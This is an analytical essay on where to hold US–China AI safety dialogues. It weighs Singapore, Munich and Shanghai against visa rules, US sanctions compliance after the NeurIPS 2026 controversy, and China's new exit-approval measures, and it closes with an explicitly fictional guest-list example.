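Singapore wants to be a centre for AI companies but can't outspend larger countries to become one, as Teo (2026) acknowledged in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*. The minister said safety is "a vital aspect of our value proposition", because firms and researchers will prefer a place that people trust. Teo also worried about depending on a few foreign companies whose systems Singapore can't fully inspect, and argued that small countries should help shape the technology. Hosting the conference gives Singapore a say in an agenda that it couldn't set through its own models or chips.

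Singapore profits from being on good terms with both the United States and China, so it has a strong motive to keep admitting participants from both, which is most of what an organiser needs from a host. A sceptic could object that Singapore is advertising itself. Fortune reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both opened applied AI labs in the city within about a year, and a government courting both American and Chinese firms has little reason to publish anything that embarrasses either. The Consensus covers only technical research and excludes AI policy, which makes agreement easier and spares the host from taking sides on regulation.

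Teo mentioned Singapore's work with the United States to align approaches to AI governance, and its 2024 policy dialogue with China, in which AI safety was a main topic. But Singapore also belongs to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which left China out. Beijing could hold that membership against Singapore, but it evidently hasn't discouraged everyone connected with the state from coming, since two researchers from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology contributed in 2026.

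Singapore looks neutral enough for researchers and companies from both China and the US, but the two conferences don't show whether it would also suit officials. The US government's view is especially hard to judge, because no US federal agency had staff on both conferences' lists, while government bodies from Britain, Japan, South Korea and the European Union did.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua talks

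The talks between Brookings and CISS began in October 2019 and had reached 14 rounds by the summer of 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They deal mainly with military uses of AI, though recent rounds have also covered loss of control and misuse by non-state groups. A few people have taken part in both these talks and Singapore's conferences. Chris Meserole helped to start the talks while at Brookings and now sits on Singapore's steering committee. Dong Ting of CISS, who works on the talks' glossary, spoke on a panel at Singapore's first exchange (CISS, *DONG Ting Attends 2025 Singapore Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

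Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes the two sides as meeting "in neutral countries on a regular basis", though the places where they have met fit that description only loosely.

| Round | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | October 2019 | Beijing |
| 2 | February 2020 | Munich |
| 8 | September 2023 | Milan |
| 9 | February 2024 | Munich |
| 10 | June 2024 | Bali |
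| 11 | October 2024 | Venice |
| 12 | February 2025 | Munich |
| 13 | November 2025 | Dubai |
| 14 | February 2026 | Munich |

The table lists nine rounds at which the teams met in person. CISS (2021) reports that the first round was in Beijing and that rounds three to five took place online during the pandemic. Six of the nine in-person rounds were in Germany or Italy, both NATO allies of the United States. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, use the phrase "third countries", which is more accurate than "neutral ground", and explain that the two teams choose venues, topics and participants by consultation. The Chinese side has therefore repeatedly agreed to meet in countries allied with the United States. For this group, neutral ground seems to mean a country other than China or the United States, and a say in the choice may matter more than the host's foreign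 policy.

The talks keep returning to Munich because they can be timed to coincide with the Munich Security Conference. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense who leads the American team, said in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that the next round would take place on the sidelines of that conference. This is the same approach as meeting beside ICLR, but with a conference for defence and foreign-policy people. On 10 February 2026, the day before round 14 began, CISS also held a separate China–Europe dialogue on AI in Munich with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, according to CISS (2026). Chinese participants need a visa for Germany but not for Singapore, though one visa could cover the talks, the dialogue and the security conference.

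Funding may have influenced some of the other venue choices. The Berggruen Institute has helped to fund the talks, and CISS (2024) reports that round 11 took place in Venice, a month after IDAIS met at Berggruen's building there. The other funder, the Australian foundation Minderoo, supported the round that CISS (2024) reports in Bali. Neither institution has explained why it chose Venice or Bali.

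The group is small but has been growing. More than 30 people attended the Dubai round (CISS, 2025), and more than 40 attended the Munich round three months later (CISS, 2026). Many participants return, whereas only three mainland contributors appear in both editions of the Singapore Consensus.

Privacy lets the talks include people who would be unlikely to put their names to a public document, so a quiet venue helps organisers much more than a famous one. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists two retired senior colonels on the Chinese team, along with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". CISS (2023) reports that a scholar from China's National University of Defense Technology helped to close the Milan round, and that Anthropic's head of geopolitics chaired a session there. Xiao and Zhu add that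 official observers attend and that both think tanks send summaries to their governments.

The members credit much of their progress to meeting in person. Meserole said in Brookings' webinar that side conversations and dinners built personal trust before the pandemic forced the talks online, and that the teams published nothing for the first few years. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs the group's war games, writes scenarios in which an accident could have been either country's fault. When the teams are in the same room, she can put Americans and Chinese on the same side of the game to work through the accident together.

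Early on, each side also wrote memos about the ways AI systems fail. Meserole considered them some of the group's most useful work. If each country believes the other ignores such failures, both have a reason to cut corners, and the memos made that belief harder to hold.

The most concrete product is a glossary. CISS proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and by February 2024 the teams had agreed on joint interpretations of 25. Later rounds covered terms for AI risk. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) describes the February 2025 meeting, where the two sides exchanged definitions of nine terms. This work is slow, and a one-day conference of a hundred people could hardly do it.

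Members of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks also suggest that they influenced nuclear policy. They had agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to launch nuclear weapons, and Kahl was "proud to say" that Biden and Xi endorsed this principle in Lima in November 2024. The talks may have had some influence, since the members agreed first, but the American government had already committed itself to human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. At most, then, the talks helped to persuade Beijing or showed both governments that a joint statement was possible. More modestly, Xiao Qian, who helps lead the Chinese team, thought the group had met its original aim of building understanding among experts, but that political tension had limited its progress and each new round of sanctions made meeting harder.

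A separate group of Americans and Chinese met in Thailand in May 2024 to discuss standards for testing military AI. One participant, a former senior US official, told DefenseScoop (*Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024) that AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in 2023 without track II talks. The participant explained that former officials can brief their old colleagues "over a beer". Meeting in a third country evidently doesn't prevent surveillance, since the same participant assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans. The participant didn't mind, because the point was to get information across.

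### Official talks between the two governments

The Thailand meeting took place at about the same time as the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The chairs were Yang Tao of the Chinese foreign ministry, Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, as Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) reported. The talks produced no decisions or joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

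Ryan Hass, who helps run the Brookings talks, called the official meeting in Geneva "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He blamed poor preparation, which let the two delegations arrive with different ideas of the agenda, a problem that the choice of Geneva did not cause.

Delegates to official talks travel on government business and their foreign ministries handle the paperwork, so the venue matters mainly as a signal. Meeting in a Swiss city keeps either government from appearing to visit the other, as one would if the talks were held in Beijing or Washington. Xiao (2026), writing in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* after Trump and Xi had agreed to resume official talks, found it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without any. Their delegations could have returned to Geneva at any time in those two years if both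 governments had wanted to.

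## Visas, sanctions rules and Chinese permission to travel

A Chinese scientist invited to an unofficial dialogue has no foreign ministry to handle the paperwork, and three things can stop the trip. The host country may refuse a visa, sanctions law may forbid the organiser to admit people from the scientist's institution, and the Chinese authorities may not let the scientist leave. Moving the meeting can solve a visa problem, but it does little about sanctions, which apply to the organiser wherever it meets. It helps with a refusal of exit approval only if the new venue is in China.

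### Getting into the United States or Britain

Chinese citizens need a visa for both countries, even for a two-day workshop. The United States usually requires a B-1 business visa, which covers conferences and consultations. Applicants normally have an interview and must convince a consular officer that they will go home afterwards. If they work on a sensitive technology, the officer can hold the case for extra checks, known as administrative processing, which have no fixed deadline. For an organiser, this can be worse than a refusal two months ahead, because a case still pending in the week of the meeting leaves too little time to invite someone else with the same expertise.

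In May 2020, President Trump signed a proclamation suspending the entry of Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. It applied to student and exchange visas, not B-1 visas. Someone refused a student visa under it could still apply for a B-1 visa to attend a workshop, though the consular officer would see the earlier refusal. An old refusal may also be why Michel Magat did not get an American visa in 1958.

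Britain's Standard Visitor visa covers conferences and meetings, and the Home Office normally aims to decide applications within about three weeks. Britain uses its Academic Technology Approval Scheme to vet foreigners who come to study or do research in sensitive subjects, but conference guests don't need this clearance.

The American and British governments publish visa outcomes by nationality but not by profession, so there is no official refusal rate for Chinese AI researchers. The rate for all Chinese visitors is a poor substitute because many of them are tourists. American scientists told The Wire China that visa restrictions on Chinese colleagues have hindered contact, but they did not quantify the effect. Britain admitted some senior Chinese scientists for a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) at Ditchley Park. IDAIS has never met in the United States, so its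 meetings provide no comparison between the two countries.

### What sanctions law asks of an organiser

An organiser can do a lot of damage by overestimating its legal duties, as NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, did in March 2026. According to The Wire China, China had overtaken the United States in papers presented at the conference the year before, and Tsinghua had replaced Google as the top contributor. On 23 March the organisers published a handbook saying they would not review or publish papers from institutions under US sanctions, with a link to a government database of the institutions they meant.

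The database was much too broad for the purpose. It included the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it, and a list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. AI News' *AI research is getting harder to separate from geopolitics* (2026), a repost of a Wired report by Will Knight and Zeyi Yang, reports that the rule would have affected researchers at Tencent and Huawei, who regularly present at NeurIPS. US law limits business with these organisations, but Knight and Yang found no rules against publishing their papers or including them in a conference.

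Chinese scientific bodies objected within days. The China Computer Federation called for a boycott unless NeurIPS changed the rule, and senior researchers resigned from conference roles (Caixin, *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants*, 2026). The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (quoted in Tang, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, 2026). Western researchers also complained, including the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who called the policy "pointless and self-destructive" (The Transmitter, *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*).

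NeurIPS withdrew the rule on 27 March. It apologised on its conference home page, *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026), and admitted that the handbook had linked to a tool covering far more restrictions than NeurIPS had to follow. It blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its legal team, and accepted responsibility as an organisation. The restriction now applies only to those on the Specially Designated Nationals list, which Knight and Yang describe as mainly for terrorist and criminal groups. Baptista reported for Reuters that the reversal came soon after the boycott call. That timing is consistent with the official explanation, since NeurIPS thanked people for pointing out the mistake, but the mistake might have lasted longer if it had drawn less attention.

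The apology didn't undo the harm from the American legal error. CAST's *Statement* (2026), issued on the day of the reversal, ended funding for scholars to attend the 2026 conference and stopped counting papers from it as representative achievements in applications for CAST's own projects. CAST kept to this position afterwards. A former area chair told The Wire China that many peers had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers.

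Moving the 2026 NeurIPS conference abroad would not have helped, because its main site was already Sydney. The NeurIPS Foundation is based in California and must follow US sanctions wherever it meets, which is why some critics wanted it to move its legal base to another country. An American non-profit running a dialogue in Singapore must also follow US sanctions. Its organisers need to check each guest's employer against the list that legally binds them, ideally with a lawyer who knows the difference between a ban on dealings and a limit on exports.

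Export controls can still affect what participants say. US rules exempt technical information presented at a conference open to the interested public. An invitation-only meeting of thirty people may not qualify, so sharing unpublished technical detail is riskier there than at NeurIPS. Discussing published work and the agenda topics IAPS recommends should cause little trouble.

### Permission to leave China

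Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026 that leading AI professionals at private Chinese firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad. The full story, in ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), relies on unnamed sources. They said that agencies had already told some start-up founders, researchers and executives about the requirement, and that officials select people based on their individual importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. Previously, some AI engineers had to report their trips but did not necessarily have to wait for approval. Prominent university researchers have faced travel restrictions for years.

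The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026). It is still credible because China has long controlled the travel of state-company executives and nuclear scientists in similar ways. It is not known how many AI specialists need approval or how often officials grant it.

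A second Bloomberg report, on 28 September, said that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives need approval even for short trips, according to 黃 (2026) in *怕都跑去美國？*, on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had told several specialists about this, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Bloomberg also said that the measures are not a blanket ban on travel and that it was unclear whether they cover the relatives of every restricted specialist. Chinese officials had not publicly confirmed the family measure by 1 October (吳, 2026, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*).

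New border rules from the State Council, China's cabinet, took effect on 15 September, between the two reports. These rules are different from the reported approvals, though news coverage tends to conflate them. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the text in Chinese and English. Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other central departments bar a citizen from leaving if the person has broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. It sets no maximum length for the ban. Article 6 requires the authorities to give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, unless this could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

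The regulation's articles on exit bans neither require AI engineers to ask permission before a trip nor mention relatives. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, conclude that the regulation does not create a completely new exit-approval system and that nobody may be stopped solely because of their job or employer. They also distinguish an employer's internal approval from a formal exit ban, which border officers enforce. A researcher whose employer refuses permission could therefore still get through passport control, but would have to face the employer on returning.

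In response to critics of the published rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China said they target people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel, according to *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. This is less reassuring for AI engineers than for tourists, because engineers may not know in advance which technical conversations count as violations. In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore says the terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders will learn how far they reach only from actual cases.

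Under Article 3, whoever issues an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy. If a guest is combining a closed dialogue with a large conference, the letter has to mention both, even if the employer would find the conference easier to approve. Song and Guan advise companies to keep records of what staff will discuss abroad, and they note that controlled technology can be transferred orally. Organisers can send an agenda with the invitation so that the employer can check it.

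Chinese researchers who need exit approval need it for any foreign venue, including visa-free Singapore. Officials might approve some destinations more readily than others. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had told top AI founders and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, though they had not banned it, so an American city is probably the worst choice. Researchers from mainland China would not need exit approval for a meeting held there. Their employers may still object to them meeting foreigners, and China's technology-export rules could still apply to what they share.

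### What a meeting in China costs Western guests

China has become easier for many foreigners to enter. The National Immigration Administration counted 24.1% more visa-free entries by foreigners in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. But exemptions depend on nationality, and Americans have ordinarily needed a visa for a simple return trip. A false statement on a visa application can now lead to an entry ban of one to five years, so guests shouldn't describe a safety dialogue as tourism.

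Organisers need to check former officials separately, because Article 5 of the new rules requires border and visa authorities to enforce entry bans on foreigners on China's countermeasures lists. Beijing has used such bans on people a track II organiser might invite. In January 2021 it barred 28 people connected with the first Trump administration, including Mike Pompeo and Matt Pottinger.

The fear of detention is harder to weigh. Chinese authorities detained Min Zin, a political analyst and US citizen, in Yunnan on 3 June 2026. The US government says they are holding him improperly, and the Chinese government says he is suspected of breaking Chinese law. An AI scientist can infer very little from one case about the risk of a three-day visit, but an employer's security department may judge that risk differently, especially if the employee knows unreleased model designs. A company may require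 approval for the trip, insist on a clean laptop or refuse to let the employee go.

Some people are cautious even though no rule restricts them. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that colleagues worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. Guests who need a security clearance have more reason to worry, as Helen Toner's warning about contacts in China suggests. Participants, including Chinese ones, may also speak less freely in Shanghai, and the published IDAIS statements don't show whether they did.

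Most of these drawbacks affect people who can choose whether to go. A Western professor who doesn't plan to work in government may face hardly any of them, while a Chinese engineer without exit approval cannot attend a meeting abroad at all. This favours holding some meetings in China, provided that the organisers don't need current lab staff or people with security clearances to attend.

### Early invitations, second sites and video

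Inviting people early is the easiest way to deal with delays. Four or five months' notice should cover most visa checks and leave time for an employer or ministry to decide. Early invitations won't prevent firm refusals, but they give a refused guest time to suggest a colleague. But a longer wait leaves more time for political changes to disrupt plans. For example, a Chinese scientist who agreed in February 2026 to attend NeurIPS would have had to reconsider in March.

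NeurIPS 2026 has its main site in Sydney and satellites in Atlanta and Paris, so an author who can't get into the United States can try Australia or France instead. This helps with visas but not with exit approval, because none of the sites is in China. A safety dialogue could meet in both Singapore and Shanghai, linked by video, so that researchers without exit approval could take part from within China.

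Splitting a dialogue between Singapore and Shanghai works better for lectures and drafting than for other activities. If everyone goes to the easier site, the Americans end up in Singapore and most of the Chinese in Shanghai, so the groups divide largely by nationality. Jacquelyn Schneider could not then put Americans and Chinese on the same side of a war game. Organisers can reduce the problem by asking a few Europeans and Canadians who can travel freely to attend in Shanghai, and asking Chinese professors who can get permission to travel to attend in Singapore.

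Remote attendance requires neither a visa nor Chinese permission to travel, and it is the only remedy that works a week before the meeting. The organiser's sanctions duties and both countries' export rules still apply, since a video call can also transfer technology. Participants will also assume that someone may be recording. Video is probably a better substitute for people who have already attended several dialogues than for newcomers. The Brookings–Tsinghua group had met twice in person before the pandemic moved its talks online. Remote contributors also miss less when the main work is drafting a text, as with the Singapore Consensus.

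### An invented guest list

Suppose an American non-profit wants four people to attend a three-day dialogue in May 2027. The invitees, all fictional, are a Tsinghua professor who tests AI models, an engineer at a Chinese AI company whom officials have told to seek approval before going abroad, an American researcher at a US company, and a former US official who advises the government and needs a security clearance. The table lists what could stop each of them from attending.

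| Guest | San Francisco | London | Singapore | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua professor | US visa; university's permission, perhaps official approval | UK visa; same permission | No visa; same permission | Little |
| Chinese company engineer | US visa; official approval, probably hardest for this city | UK visa; official approval | No visa; official approval | Employer's consent |
| US company researcher | Nothing | Online travel authorisation | Nothing | Chinese visa; employer's travel rules |
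| Former US official | Nothing | Online travel authorisation | Nothing | Chinese visa; countermeasures lists; clearance |

In every city the non-profit has to check the engineer's company against the list of Specially Designated Nationals.

Some made-up odds show how the barriers combine. Suppose the professor has a 90% chance of getting permission to go abroad and the engineer 50%, and each has an 80% chance of getting an American or British visa in time. The US researcher has a 70% chance of getting to Shanghai and the former official 50%. Suppose also that these outcomes are independent and that nothing else stops anyone from attending.

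The expected attendance is then nearly the same in every city: 3.1 of the four in San Francisco or London, 3.4 in Singapore and 3.2 in Shanghai. The chance that all four come varies much more, at 29% in San Francisco or London, 45% in Singapore and 35% in Shanghai. Singapore is the best choice on these numbers, but only if the engineer's chance of exit approval is above about 39%. Below that, Shanghai is more likely to get all four.

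The organiser can't look up the chance of approval, but the engineer's employer may have a fair idea of it, so the organiser should ask the engineer before booking anything. If approval looks unlikely and the engineer's work is central to the agenda, the organiser should try Shanghai and find out early whether the former official would go. If the former official matters more, it should book Singapore, ask whether the Chinese company has a suitable colleague in its office there, and keep a video link ready for the engineer.
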